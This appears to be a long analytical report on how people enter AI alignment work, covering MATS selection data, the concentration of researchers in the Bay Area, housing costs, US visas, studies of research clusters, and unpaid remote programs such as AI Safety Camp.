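The best evidence about people with low central scores comes from those whom mentors saw anyway. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* follows several such groups among the experimental applicants of summer 2026:

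| Group | People | Ranked by mentors |
|---|---|---|
| All finalists | 791 | 19% |
| Trained with one particular mentor, passed the central review | 9 | 56% |
| Trained with the same mentor, failed the central review | 14 | 57% |
| Failed the central review, let through for a top coding score | 14 | 36% |
| Recommended to other mentors by a language model | 118 | 11% |
| Failed the central review, no other route | 892 | 0% |

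Among people who had trained with the mentor, passing the central review made no difference to their chance of being ranked. Eight of the 14 who failed were ranked, mostly through the mentor's own separate selection process, as were five of the nine who passed. MATS argues that the composite correctly placed the 14 below its bar, because they averaged 2.12 and the nine averaged 2.87. Those averages show only that the scores were calculated according to the formula. The mentor had watched these people work and wanted many of those who failed.

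Watching somebody do research, with guidance, measures research ability more directly than scoring their CV. It may also be less of a burden on the applicant than a year of building up publications, if the training is short or paid. But the mentor had presumably selected people for the training, and may have preferred them partly because they were familiar. With 14 people, the true rate could be anywhere from a third to nearly 80%. None of the 14 had been rated as fellows when MATS did the analysis, so the analysis can't show whether the mentor or the composite was right.

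The group with top coding scores also did at least as well as ordinary finalists. MATS compares them with the 14 lowest-scoring regular finalists, none of whom mentors ranked, and concludes that this route clearly added value. But those 14 finalists had an average composite of 0.06 on a scale that goes up to 4, which suggests missing scores more than weak candidates. It is fairer to compare the high-coding group with all finalists, who had a 19% success rate. A group with that same underlying rate could get five successes out of 14 by luck, as the high-coding group did. It would also be hasty to count this result in favour of the coding test, because in earlier cohorts the test predicted selection but not performance.

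The largest gap in the evidence concerns the 892 people in the last row, because hardly any mentor looked at them. MATS uses the zero for this group as a baseline for judging the other routes, but it doesn't show that the composite was right about them. If mentors would have ranked even 3% of them, that would be 27 more people, compared with the 147 experimental applicants they did rank. The evidence reasonably supports half of the usual reading of these results, that the scores barely order strong applicants. The other half, that they screen out weak applicants, is plausible because average composites in this group were well below the finalists', but nobody has observed how any of these people would do as researchers.

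Following up rejected applicants would not be simple. MATS's survey covered only former fellows. Of the 123 who responded, 30 credited the program with strengthening their CV, almost as many as the 32 who credited it with improving their skills. If rejected applicants later did worse, not having MATS on their CV could be part of the reason.

Evidence from other employers doesn't settle the question either. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) examined what predicted success among 85 applicants for a software engineering post, but it defined success as passing the stages of its own hiring process. The ranking data from MATS has the same limitation. *A Critical Disconnect*, by Burkhardt, Parekh and colleagues, compared application data with later performance at five emergency medicine training programs and found that selection factors did not correlate with interns' performance. It too could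 cover only people the programs had admitted.

### Money and place

None of the 31 analyses breaks results down by savings, country or place of residence, so they can't show directly whether MATS selects for people with more savings to live on. The closest, MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, covers education and whether applicants were students.

MATS pays all its fellows a stipend and gives them mentors, so savings should matter much less during the program than before it. If a good application reflected only months of free time, reviewers' scores should not have predicted fellows' ratings once the program began. In the eighth and ninth cohorts they still did to some extent, which is evidence against only the most extreme version of the substitution claim.

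A milder version of the argument still holds, because someone who lived on savings for a year while learning to do research really will be better at it when the fellowship begins, and a mentor's rating twelve weeks later will reflect that head start. An equally able person without the savings might have caught up after another six months. To distinguish ability from a head start, MATS would need to know what each fellow lived on before applying, and then rate them again a year or two after the program, when the head start should have faded.

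## How alignment research came to gather in the Bay Area, and who can move there

Most MATS fellows work in Berkeley, close to many of the organisations that might hire them afterwards. The cluster began when a few people moved to California to be near donors, years before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

### How the hub formed

The Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was one of the first organisations to work on alignment. It moved to the Bay Area in February 2005. In its announcement, quoted in Ruby's *The SF Bay Area*, the institute said the move would help it "stay in better contact with donors" and find staff and collaborators. Over the next few years the investor Peter Thiel became a key donor, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

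GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, finished moving from New York to San Francisco in February 2013, when it had about five staff. It shared an office there with Good Ventures, a new foundation that had given $2 million to GiveWell's top charities the year before (GiveWell, 2013). GiveWell worked mostly on global health, so the move had little to do with AI at the time. But its partnership with Good Ventures grew into Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving.

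The AI companies came later. McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* dates OpenAI to 2016 and Anthropic to 2021. UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI also started in 2016. Redwood Research, the Alignment Research Center, MATS and Constellation started in 2021, and the evaluation group METR in 2023.

80,000 Hours decided in May 2016 to move to the Bay Area but returned to the UK in 2019, when the funders and OpenAI were still in the Bay Area.

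### Donors, companies and friends

The wish to be near donors explains the moves of 2005 and 2013, which both happened before OpenAI was founded. Donors and AI companies aren't entirely separate reasons for coming, because much of the donors' money came from the technology industry. Since 2021 the companies have probably mattered more, because they employ many safety researchers.

Friends seem to be the main reason people find it hard to leave. In 2020, when the pandemic had loosened people's ties to their offices, MIRI was considering a move to the Toronto area or rural New Hampshire. *Location Discussion Takeaways* (2020), by a MIRI employee writing in a personal capacity, summarises the debate that followed among rationalists, the wider community around MIRI and the LessWrong forum. The author estimated that at least 400 of them lived in the Bay Area, by counting about 38 shared houses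 and assuming that each held five people and that half the community lived in such houses. When the author and some housemates went through everyone they knew, they could think of only five people who might follow MIRI to rural New Hampshire.

The author disliked living in the Bay Area and would have moved everyone to Oxford if that were possible, but still recommended staying. People found partners, collaborators and new jobs through the community, and nobody could move part of it without disrupting the rest. The area also had plenty of other well-paid work, especially for programmers. Someone who left an alignment job could find other work without losing their friends, unlike in a small town where MIRI was the only employer.

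Others thought the hub did harm, and the same author conceded that local groups elsewhere might be stronger without a "Berkeley brain drain". *Changes in Community Dynamics* put more emphasis on this worry, arguing that local groups, which supply new people, may collapse if the central organisations keep hiring away their best organisers. Some people who moved were unhappy. Ruby quotes a 2017 account of newcomers who expected a community and found a few well-connected people whom everyone was trying to meet.

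MIRI stayed in Berkeley. The arguments for staying were reasonable for the 400 people already there, all of whom had managed to move. But an able person in Lagos or Bangalore who couldn't move there had no friends in Berkeley to lose, so those arguments gave them little reason to want MIRI to stay.

How anyone could help people who can't move also depends on what most strongly draws researchers to the Bay Area. A funder can send money to another city and an AI company can open an office there, but a circle of several hundred friends is much harder to reproduce.

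### How concentrated the field is

There is no published count of alignment researchers by city. McAleese's list gives staff numbers for each organisation but no addresses, so this rough estimate counts all of an organisation's staff at its main office. On that basis, about 255 of the 604 technical staff, or 42%, worked for organisations based in the Bay Area in 2025. The largest were Anthropic (40), METR (31) and Goodfire (29). Several small groups are hard to place, and including those most likely to be in the Bay Area raises its share to about 47%. London had about 20%, mostly at the UK AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind.

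This estimate could easily be off by several percentage points. If Anthropic had 100 safety researchers instead of 40, the Bay Area's lower figure would rise from 42% to 47%. A commenter pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing, and including them would lower the Bay Area's share. Staff also don't always live where their employer has its main office.

Policy work is more spread out. By the same estimate, about a fifth of the non-technical staff are in the Bay Area, because the biggest employers on that list are the European AI Office in Brussels and GovAI in Britain.

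Job listings show a similar pattern across the field. *Alignment-related jobs outside of London/SF*, an undated and fairly old discussion, includes a count from 80,000 Hours' job board, where 61 of 112 openings in AI safety and policy were in San Francisco and 16 in London. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) covers three years of the same board and gives employers but not locations. Anthropic placed 253 of the postings and the UK AI Security Institute 215, so London may be closer to San Francisco in number of jobs than the older count implies. However, the same job can appear more than once over the three years.

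| What is counted | Bay Area | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety staff, by employer's main office, 2025 | 42–47% | London 20% |
| Non-technical safety staff, by the same method | About 20% | Brussels at least 10% |
| Safety and policy openings, undated | 54% (San Francisco) | London 14% |
| The 500 highest-valued AI companies, 2026 | At least 24% | New York 9%, London 4% |
| AI safety articles, 2019–2024 | Not given (whole US 21%) | China 12%, UK 4% |

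The company figures are totals for the Bay Area cities listed in Site Selection's *Bay Area Bonanza*. Technical safety work appears to be more geographically concentrated than the AI industry. CBRE (2026), a property firm that tracks technology jobs, found that the Bay Area, New York, Seattle and Washington together held 37% of AI jobs in the United States. The Bay Area alone seems to have more than 37% of the world's technical safety staff, at least by McAleese's definition.

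The last row of the table uses a much broader definition. The Emerging Technology Observatory counts English-language articles on AI safety by the country of their authors' institutions. The American total is 11,829, only 21% of the world's, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide in six years. The 600 or so people on McAleese's technical list would each have had to write 15 a year to produce that many, so people McAleese didn't count must have written most of them.

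Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh has the most articles of any institution, with 646, followed by Tsinghua University in Beijing with 588. Stanford and Berkeley together have at most 857, or 1.5% of the total. In a smaller set of much more heavily cited articles, they have about 3%, while the American share rises to 30%. The number of articles is growing faster outside the United States. Between 2019 and 2024, it rose by 66% in the United States, 365% in China and 1,481% in India, which started from a low base.

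Both counts are imperfect. Some of the 56,000 articles probably have little to do with controlling very capable AI systems. A list of safety organisations misses people like the academics in Pittsburgh, and its total depends on how broad its criteria are. In its little-known directory, *AI Safety Organisations*, Failure First lists 117 organisations in 16 countries, including one whose safety mission it couldn't confirm.

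A better headcount may come from MATS, which paid a contractor to map the whole field in spring 2026. The contractor expects MATS to publish the results, according to *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), the contractor's own account. The notes describe people who appear at several organisations at once, and organisations where perhaps 10–25% of the work concerns AI, both of which make counting difficult. Contractors are just as hard to count, and the one who did the mapping was not included.

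The two definitions lead to different career advice. A student who wants to publish on AI safety can do a PhD in any of dozens of cities, but one who wants to work at METR or Redwood Research will usually have to consider living in Berkeley.

### Rent against a stipend

Housing in Berkeley was expensive even before the current AI boom. Ruby quotes a 2017 advertisement for a house on Ward Street, which was then becoming the centre of the local rationalist scene. The house had three bedrooms and one bathroom, and rented for $4,100 a month, or about $1,370 a room. The table compares that 2017 rent with what people entering the field earn now.

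| Monthly income before tax | One room | Whole house |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 (Möhn's budget) | 27% | 82% |
| $8,333 (a salary of $100,000) | 16% | 49% |
| $8,400 (Astra Fellowship) | 16% | 49% |
| $16,700 (Anthropic's fellowship) | 8% | 25% |

Rent would take more of a salary today. As a guide to salaries, ZipRecruiter (2026) listed a head of social media job at the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco at $100,000 to $170,000 a year. That is not a junior post, so many newcomers will earn less.

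Once the pay begins, rent isn't much of an obstacle for a single person happy to share a house, and MATS fellows don't have to pay it. At 2017 rents, a parent who needs the whole house would spend half of an Astra stipend on it, before tax or childcare.

Rent matters most to people who have no pay yet. Six months in one of those rooms would cost about $8,200, plus food and health insurance. Someone who stayed with their parents could spend the same money on several more months of study, so moving to Berkeley early in the hope of meeting people means running out of savings sooner. Newcomers also have a harder time finding a cheap room, because they don't yet have friends in the community to help them.

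### Visas

Many researchers abroad have wanted to move to the United States. *The Immigration Preferences of Top AI Researchers*, an older survey of people who had published at leading machine learning conferences, found that nearly 60% of those outside the country thought they had more than a 25% chance of moving there within three years. The figure was 35% for moving to the United Kingdom and 28% for moving to Canada.

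Moving takes time even with an employer's help. According to the reports Ruby collects, 80,000 Hours had trustees, money and an office when it decided to move in May 2016, but it didn't have visas for all its staff until April 2017. An individual with six months of savings could not have waited those eleven months.

Three visas matter most to alignment researchers. The J-1, which MATS and Astra arrange, covers their fellowships but isn't a route to a permanent job. Some J-1 holders have to spend two years in their home country before they can get an H-1B.

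The O-1 visa is for people of "extraordinary ability". It has no annual limit, but an American employer or agent must petition for the applicant, who has to show evidence such as prizes, influential publications, high pay or experience judging other people's work. Most beginners can't. Someone who lived on savings for two years while building a publication record might, so money as well as ability can help a person qualify.

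The H-1B is the usual visa for skilled jobs. Most companies must enter a lottery for 85,000 places a year. Universities and non-profit research organisations are exempt from the limit, which should help alignment non-profits that qualify.

In September 2025, however, President Trump announced a $100,000 fee for new H-1B petitions, and non-profits have no general exemption. In October, the immigration service said the fee applied to workers outside the United States, and generally not to people already in the country who were changing from, say, a student visa. A federal judge upheld the fee in December 2025. The original order was to last twelve months unless the president extended it, so an employer making an offer abroad now needs to check whether the fee is still in force. EA Crux Project's *AI Talent Concentration* says a legal challenge or reversal is possible, and suggests that the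 fee greatly changes the economics of start-ups.

A flat fee raises the cost of junior hires proportionally more than that of senior ones. An H-1B lasts up to three years at first, so the fee comes to about $33,000 a year. That adds a third to the cost of someone earning $100,000 and less than a tenth to the cost of someone earning $350,000. A small organisation choosing between two equally good beginners would have a strong reason to prefer the one who had already studied in America, and that person's parents may well have paid for the degree.

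### Partners, children and established careers

Moving is often harder for people in the middle of a career than for students. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* argues that many jobs in the field require or strongly favour relocation, and that experienced professionals often can't move, however convinced they are that the work matters. It lists Seattle, Los Angeles, Dallas, Austin, Denver, Atlanta and Montreal as cities with plenty of technical talent but no AI safety hub.

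Moving can cost a household much more than the rent. Suppose two partners in Denver each earn $110,000, and one gets an alignment job in Berkeley at $140,000. If the other has to resign, their joint income falls by $80,000 a year until that partner finds new work. A software developer might find a job in San Francisco within weeks, but a teacher would first have to deal with California's licensing rules, and someone with a small local business might have to start again.

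A foreign researcher's visa may determine whether their partner can work. The spouse of a J-1 holder can apply for permission to work. The spouse of an O-1 holder can't work on a dependant's visa, and the spouse of an H-1B holder usually has to wait until the family is far along in applying for permanent residence. A married researcher might therefore be unable to afford to take an offer that an equally able single researcher could accept.

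A three-month fellowship is in some ways harder for a family than a permanent job. A couple might move their children to a new school for a career, but few would do it for 12 weeks with no guarantee of an extension. If one parent goes alone instead, the other has to do all the childcare.

### What people nearby get to hear

People who live near the organisations can meet staff, visit offices and hear about unadvertised work. This could give them an advantage over equally able applicants elsewhere, even if employers don't care where applicants live.

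MATS Research interviewed people who hire for the field and found that the strongest signal was having worked with a candidate or having a trusted colleague's endorsement, ahead of credentials, job interviews and even publications. Ordinary academic references help little because, as one interviewee complained, every professor calls their students brilliant.

Alex Altair, who was choosing people for a small research team called Dovetail, told Transformer that someone Altair already knew was much easier to take on, because a stranger from the internet had to be vetted first. Choosing acquaintances saves time and may well lead to good hires, but a stranger has to overcome a doubt that an equally able acquaintance doesn't face.

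A hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be. An employer gets 200 applications from equally able people, 40 of whom live nearby. The employer ignores addresses but interviews only applicants who have a referee the employer knows. Half of the 40 nearby applicants have one (20 people), as do 5% of the other 160 (8 people). If the employer chooses 14 of these 28 at random, on average 10 will live nearby and 4 will live elsewhere. An applicant who lives nearby therefore has a 25% chance of an interview, and one who lives elsewhere has a 2.5% chance.

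*What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* reports that many organisations fill positions in closed rounds without advertising. It also found that much of what people know about the field's hiring needs was unwritten, or kept in private documents that organisers shared when they ran into each other at conferences. People who live elsewhere can attend a conference if they can pay for the flight and get a visitor's visa.

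*Location Discussion Takeaways* reports that its writer and Oliver Habryka had each worked at four organisations in or near the community, and attributes this to so many organisations being in one place. Habryka thought it very unlikely that he would have relaunched LessWrong without knowing one collaborator socially. He and the writer had probably moved to the Bay Area because of MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran workshops on reasoning.

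CFAR's 2017 report on its own participants, which Ruby cites, found that having moved to the Bay Area because of CFAR was one of the strongest predictors of an increase in a participant's expected impact. This is weak evidence that moving helped, because the people who moved were presumably more committed already, and more of them could afford to move. CFAR may also have counted a job at a local organisation as part of a participant's impact.

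The MATS data also suggest this, since mentors there favoured applicants who had a referee inside the field, but the data don't show where those applicants lived. No employer seems to have published a comparison of local and distant applicants. Living nearby doesn't guarantee access, since the newcomers who couldn't get time with the few well-connected people in 2017 were living in Berkeley and paying its rents.

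### Whether employers would hire from anywhere

Some employers say they're open to taking people who can't move. In *Alignment-related jobs outside of London/SF*, a member of the Center on Long-Term Risk replied that the center was open to remote work. It preferred its summer fellows to come to London but had taken one fully remote fellow the year before. Another reply described FAR.AI, a research organisation in Berkeley, as friendly to remote work. That still seems true for at least some of its jobs. In spring 2026, *Jobs*, a listing of AI safety vacancies, included a FAR.AI operations role open to applicants anywhere in the world.

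Employers often complain about a shortage of experienced people, so they also have a good reason to look further afield. Some will even open an office near the people they want to hire. The UK AI Security Institute had just over 30 staff in London when it planned a San Francisco office, partly to recruit from the Bay Area, according to a news report on Longterm Wiki.

Remote jobs appear to be a minority. In the old job-board count, 35 of 112 openings were outside San Francisco and London, and those 35 included office jobs in other cities as well as remote ones. In May 2026, ZipRecruiter labelled 89% of the Center for AI Safety's openings as on-site, though that is only one organisation, and job sites often get such labels wrong.

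The two views can both be true. An employer can be willing to hire a stranger in Denver and still hardly ever do it, because the evidence it trusts most comes from people who have worked with the candidate, and those people mostly live in Berkeley or London. In that case, advertising a job as remote would help only applicants whom those people already knew.

Some organisations that spoke to MATS Research suggested four-week work trials, which would let them try out four or five times as many people as a fellowship does. If the trials were paid and remote, someone in Denver whom the organisations don't know could use one to demonstrate their ability. A trial would still be difficult for anyone whose current employer won't give them four weeks off.

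## Whether working in the same city makes researchers more productive

If researchers do better work when they live near one another, employers have a good reason to ask people to move to Berkeley, even though some able people can't. Economists call this gain an agglomeration effect. Nobody seems to have measured it for alignment researchers, so the evidence has to come from studies of inventors and of scientists in older fields.

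### Inventors in large clusters

*The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (Moretti, 2021) follows 109,846 inventors, using patents filed between 1971 and 2007. It reports that the ten cities with the most inventors in each field have 69% of all US inventors in computer science and 77% in semiconductors. Moretti found that inventors filed about 5% more patents when their city had twice as many inventors in their field. By the rough count in the previous section, the Bay Area has about twice as many technical safety researchers as London. If the estimate carried over, someone who moved from London to Berkeley would get about 5% more done.

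Moretti compared each inventor with the same inventor at times when the cluster around them was larger or smaller, so lifelong differences in talent between people in large and small clusters can't produce the result. But people might move to large clusters just as their careers take off, so Moretti also looked at the years around each move. If rising careers explained the result, inventors' patents should have started to increase before they moved. Something local, such as a subsidy, might also both attract inventors and help them patent. To address this, Moretti predicted changes in each cluster's size from changes in the number of inventors in other cities, which a local subsidy shouldn't affect.

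Neither of those extra checks holds up. According to Wiebe's (2026) comment on Moretti's paper, the analysis of moves didn't use the change in cluster size that came with each move. When Wiebe used it, the effect disappeared. A coding error made the other check compare numbers of inventors between cities instead of over time within a city. After Wiebe corrected this, the estimates were no longer statistically significant. Wiebe has not shown that clusters don't help, because the data may misclassify some moves, which could hide a real effect. The journal that published Moretti's paper accepted the comment, which almost never happens, according to *The Effect of High-Tech Statistical Analysis on the P-values of Top Researchers* (2026).

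Moretti had also reported that patents from larger clusters were better, but Wiebe found the reverse. In the appendix to the comment, Wiebe estimates that doubling a cluster's size goes with about 4% more patents per inventor but about 5% fewer citations per patent. Companies in large clusters may be filing weak patents to use in lawsuits. On average, the increase in patents and the drop in citations roughly cancel, although the link between cluster size and patenting is much stronger in the largest clusters.

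Moretti's paper was Coefficient Giving's main evidence on technology clusters in support of its housing grants, and the organization had hired Wiebe to extend the paper. In *Moretti replication published in AER*, Wiebe advises readers not to let the original paper change their minds much.

There is better evidence that people learn from their neighbours. *Marshall meets Bartik* (Murata and Nakajima, 2026) tracked 9,178 moves by top inventors, the most productive 5%, between American commuting zones from 1977 to 2009. Top inventors tend to move to places that are already doing well, so the paper used only the part of this migration that it could predict from income taxes in other states. If New Jersey raises taxes on high earners, for example, some of its inventors may move to California for reasons unrelated to how inventors there are doing. Each additional arrival raised local patenting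 by 6%. The gain was 4% among inventors who had never shared an employer or a patent with the newcomers.

This method fails if taxes in other states affect local inventors in some other way, for instance by driving whole companies to move. It also counts patents without measuring their quality. And the 6% can't apply everywhere. About 22 top inventors a year moved to the Santa Clara area, and if each had raised patenting there by 6%, it would have more than doubled every year. The average zone gained only one every two and a half years, and the estimate probably describes places like that best. The estimate therefore supports the idea that a strong newcomer helps the people nearby, but it doesn't show that the newcomer should join the largest hub.

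### Scientists who lost colleagues

In 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and "politically unreliable" scholars from German universities. *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2008) uses these dismissals to measure how colleagues affect a scientist's productivity. It compares scientists who kept their posts in departments that lost people with scientists in departments that lost nobody. The data cover physicists, chemists and mathematicians at 33 universities from 1925 to 1938. Between 13% and 18% of the scientists in each field lost their posts, including Albert Einstein and John von Neumann. Göttingen alone lost 11 mathematicians.

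Those who stayed published about as much as before. Neither the number nor the quality of the colleagues they had lost made a detectable difference, even within the same specialism. The published version, *Peer effects in science* (2011), concludes that even very high-quality scientists did not affect the productivity of their local peers. Losing a co-author did reduce a scientist's output, by 12.5% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry according to the 2008 draft, but only if the two had written together within the previous four years.

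The dismissals also gave the scientists who stayed extra teaching and left professorships vacant. The extra teaching should have reduced their output and made the dismissed colleagues look more valuable than they were, so it can't explain why Waldinger found no effect. The vacancies are a bigger worry, because they might have hidden a loss by making people work harder. But Waldinger found that scientists in the affected departments were no more likely to hold a professorship afterwards, which weakens this explanation. It is less clear how far the result applies to a field where research topics change within months, or to a whole city rather than a department.

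The result also concerns established scientists. Waldinger (2010), in *Quality matters*, used the expulsion of mathematics professors to study their PhD students. An increase of one standard deviation in the quality of the local faculty raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points. In another version of *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger explains the contrast by young researchers' lack of a professional network outside their own university. If the same is true in alignment, living near good researchers helps newcomers most, who are also the least able to pay Berkeley rents.

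A study of a more recent period found a similar result for co-authors. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) examined 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly while still active. It matched about 5,000 of their co-authors with similar researchers whose own eminent co-author had not died. After the death, the co-authors' output, weighted by journal standing, fell by 5–8% and did not recover.

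About one in eight of these co-authors worked at the same institution as the scientist who died, and they lost no more than the others. Closeness of subject mattered more, as the quarter whose topics overlapped most with the dead scientist's lost roughly a further 11%. Azoulay and colleagues warn that universities may have compensated local colleagues for the loss, which would hide part of the effect of distance. Everyone in the sample had already written with the eminent scientist, so the study can't detect whether working in the same building helped some of them meet.

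### Teams spread over several cities

*Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2023) compares teams in one city with teams spread over several, using 20 million papers published between 1960 and 2020 and 4 million patent applications. It counts a paper as disruptive if later work tends to cite it without citing the research it built on. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on DNA scores near the top of this measure, and the 2001 human genome paper scores near the bottom.

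In the raw data, 28% of papers by teams based in the same city were disruptive, compared with 22% when the authors were more than 600 km apart. But the gap shrank to 20.4% against 19.5% once Lin and colleagues accounted for differences in team size, field and seniority and compared the same authors in both kinds of team. Papers by distant teams also received more citations on average, so the penalty applies to disruption and not to influence in general.

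Their evidence on how teams divide the work may matter more for newcomers. Lin and colleagues collected nearly 90,000 of the statements that some journals publish describing each author's contribution. The same scientists helped conceive the research in 63% of the papers they wrote with people in the same city and 51% of those they wrote with people elsewhere. In local teams, two authors conceived the work together about 34% of the time, whether or not one was far more cited than the other. In distant teams, the figure fell from 33% for equally cited authors to 23% for pairs with the largest citation gaps.

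Distance may not be the cause. A scientist who needs a particular dataset or technique may look for someone in another city to supply it, and that person would have had little part in the original idea even if they had worked in the same city.

The studies also disagree about the most recent decade. *Disrupting Science* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) examined more than ten million teams in 11 fields and also found a penalty for distance on average, but the penalty reversed after 2010, when distant teams became more likely to produce breakthroughs. The University of Oxford's *Long-distance collaboration makes scientific breakthroughs more likely* links the change to tools such as Zoom, Google Drive and Slack. Lin and colleagues, however, report a penalty in every period. Frey worked on both papers, and both rely on citations, so whether distance helps or hurts seems to depend on fairly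 technical choices. The effect is too uncertain to justify turning away a good researcher who can't move.

### Which gains require living in one city

A city can help researchers in several ways, and different studies measure the effects of different ones. In a large local labour market, people can find a job that suits them and change employers without moving house. The inventors Moretti studied could have benefited from this without learning anything from their neighbours. This benefit requires living near many employers, unless they hire remotely. Some of it also goes only to the resident. If a researcher in Berkeley gets a job ahead of an equally able one in Denver by hearing about it first, the field is no better off.

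Particular collaborators seem to matter a great deal, but they don't have to live nearby. In *Superstar Extinction*, researchers' output fell about as much after the death of a co-author at another institution as after the death of one at their own. A researcher in Bangalore could have a close collaborator in Berkeley if the two had some way to meet and learn to trust each other. A 12-week fellowship might be long enough for that.

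The best argument for living close together is the conversation it allows. The inventors in Murata and Nakajima's study gained from newcomers with whom they had no formal connection, and this fits the finding that distant colleagues share less of the early thinking. But people can talk in person without living in the same city all year. Lin and colleagues classify teams by their members' addresses, so their data can't show whether teams avoid the penalty if they spend the first month together and then separate. That arrangement would suit many people who can't move, and a research organisation could test it fairly cheaply by varying how long new teams spend together at the start.

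### Shared assumptions

Concentrating researchers in one city may also narrow the range of their ideas. People who live and eat together and share funders hear the same arguments and can end up overlooking the same things. Their projects then tend to fail for the same reason.

Suppose ten teams each have a 10% chance of finding a method that works. If their chances are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. If all ten depend on the same assumption, and so succeed or fail together, the chance is 10%. If the teams are split evenly between two cities, and those in each city share a separate assumption, it is 19%. Real teams would fall somewhere between these extremes, and teams that work closely on one approach may also improve its chances.

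Biomedical research offers some evidence that a field can become closed to outsiders. *Azoulay on Star Scientists* (2015) summarises a later study of what happened to whole fields after a leading scientist died. The scientist's collaborators published much less in the field, but the number of articles by everyone else rose by 8%. These new articles were more likely than usual to be highly cited and often came from people who hadn't worked in the field before, which suggests that outsiders with good ideas had been staying away.

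Those fields had members all over the country, though, so a field can become closed without a hub. If alignment researchers spread out but still looked to the same few leaders and funders, their bets might stay just as correlated. The way a field selects people can also make their bets more alike. MATS mentors, for example, favoured applicants whose ordering of AI risks was close to a reference list. Those applicants may have been better informed, but a field that selects this way will contain less disagreement wherever its researchers live.

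Nobody seems to have published a comparison of research agendas in the Bay Area and London. Someone could sort several years of papers by topic and by their assumptions about future AI systems, then check whether papers from the same city resemble each other more than papers from different cities. But any difference would be hard to attribute to location, because London's biggest employers of AI safety researchers are a government institute and Google DeepMind, whose agendas would probably differ from those of Berkeley non-profits even if they were all in the same city.

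Following people who move would be more informative. If researchers who go to Berkeley adopt the priorities common there faster than similar colleagues at the same employer who stay in London, living in Berkeley has probably influenced them. Good evidence might have persuaded them, but then researchers elsewhere who read the same evidence should change their minds too, perhaps a little later. If they don't, social pressure becomes a more likely explanation.

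Defenders of the hub can reply that people disagree more easily in person. An objection over lunch is less risky than a written one, which may be public, permanent and easy to take as an attack. Lin and colleagues' results give this some support, because junior and senior authors in the same city more often shape the research together, though the junior author may just be agreeing with the senior one. The hub could also make small disagreements easier but large ones harder, because a newcomer whose housemates, friends and possible employers all belong to the same circle has more to lose by disagreeing than someone with a separate life in Montreal.

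### The gain against the people excluded

Concentrating researchers in one city benefits the field overall if the gain in productivity among those who live there is larger than the loss of able people who can't. The size of that loss depends mostly on whether the field is short of people or jobs.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 would-be researchers, half can move to the hub. The average researcher would produce one unit of research a year, and one who is a standard deviation above average in ability would produce 1.5 units. Living in the hub is assumed to raise a person's output by 5%, which is Moretti's original estimate for doubling a cluster and may be too high. In the first case, there is a post for everybody. In the second, there are 20 posts, and employers' assessments correlate with ability at 0.35, the corrected figure for MATS's human reviewers. All the figures except the 5% and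 the 0.35 are invented.

| Units of research a year | Posts for all 1,000 | 20 posts |
|---|---|---|
| Hire from anywhere, no hub | 1,000 | 28.4 |
| Hire only people who can move, no gain from the hub | 500 | 27.5 |
| Hire only people who can move, 5% gain | 525 | 28.9 |
| Gain needed to break even | 100% | 3.4% |

When there is a post for everybody, each person excluded is a researcher lost. To make up for that loss, the hub would have to double the output of those who remain, and none of the studies suggests a gain close to that. When there are only 20 posts, somebody nearly as good takes the place of each person excluded, so even a small gain in output makes up for the loss.

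The second result is fragile. If a standard deviation of ability is worth a full unit instead of half, the break-even gain rises to 5.4%, and the hub is no longer worthwhile. Better selection or a heavy tail of talent would also raise the break-even gain.

Employers can probably replace a beginner who won't move, because fellowships train many more people each year than there are new posts. Beginners may also gain more from moving, since the PhD students Waldinger studied benefited a lot from good local faculty. Experienced researchers are harder to replace. Employers complain that they can't find enough of them, so turning one away may leave a post empty, and the established scientists Waldinger studied got no measurable benefit from the colleagues around them. An employer therefore has a better reason to insist on Berkeley for a first job than for a senior one. But beginners most need someone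 else to pay for the move, as MATS does for its fellows.

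## Unpaid and remote programs, and offices in other cities

People who can't leave a job or a city can still do alignment research in the evenings. Several online programs ask for 5 to 20 hours a week and take people with no research record. Few pay, and the largest now rejects most of its applicants.

### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp has run since 2018. Möhn couldn't afford to attend the 2020 camp in Toronto, which moved online anyway because of COVID. The camp is still held online.

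Each AI Safety Camp project starts with a lead who has an idea and some research experience. The camp helps the lead turn the idea into a plan and then opens applications, and the lead picks a team from the applicants. The camp's *11th edition*, held from January to April 2026, offered 27 public projects. Everyone had to work 10 hours a week and join weekly meetings, for a total of about 130 hours. Leads can be fairly new to the field. One thought they had probably been too inexperienced to lead a project at SPAR, but the camp had judged their application largely on the idea.

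When it has the money, AI Safety Camp pays leads $1,500 and team members $1,000 for the three months, or roughly $12 and $8 an hour. It pays leads first, then team members in low-income countries, then everyone else. For its 10th edition, the camp had enough for about 24 leads and 28 people in low-income countries. It had nothing for the other team members, up to 78 of whom would have qualified.

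The organisers have had trouble paying themselves too. In early 2024, the organisers of AI Safety Camp warned that they were running out of money to live on, and that the program would probably end if they had to find other work. Donors on Manifund, a site where people fund projects in public, gave $65,500 for the next edition. A year later the organisers asked for money again and listed what different amounts would fund. With $40,000, plus some money left over from earlier camps, two organisers would run 25 projects and be paid $30,500 each. With $300,000, the camp would have 40 projects with stipends.

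One small donor didn't understand why others weren't more enthusiastic about the camp, and wondered whether its quality had dropped. The donor also disliked the camp's support for projects that aim to stop or pause AI development.

In January 2026, Remmelt Ellen was seeking $90,000 through *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp* and had raised nothing yet. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a large donor to AI safety, had offered to match donations until the end of March. AI Safety Camp's published budget covers organisers' salaries and up to $1,000 per project for software and computing, but no stipends for participants. Larkin lists team applications for 13 to 29 November 2026, so the 12th edition appears to be going ahead.

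### How many researchers the camp produced

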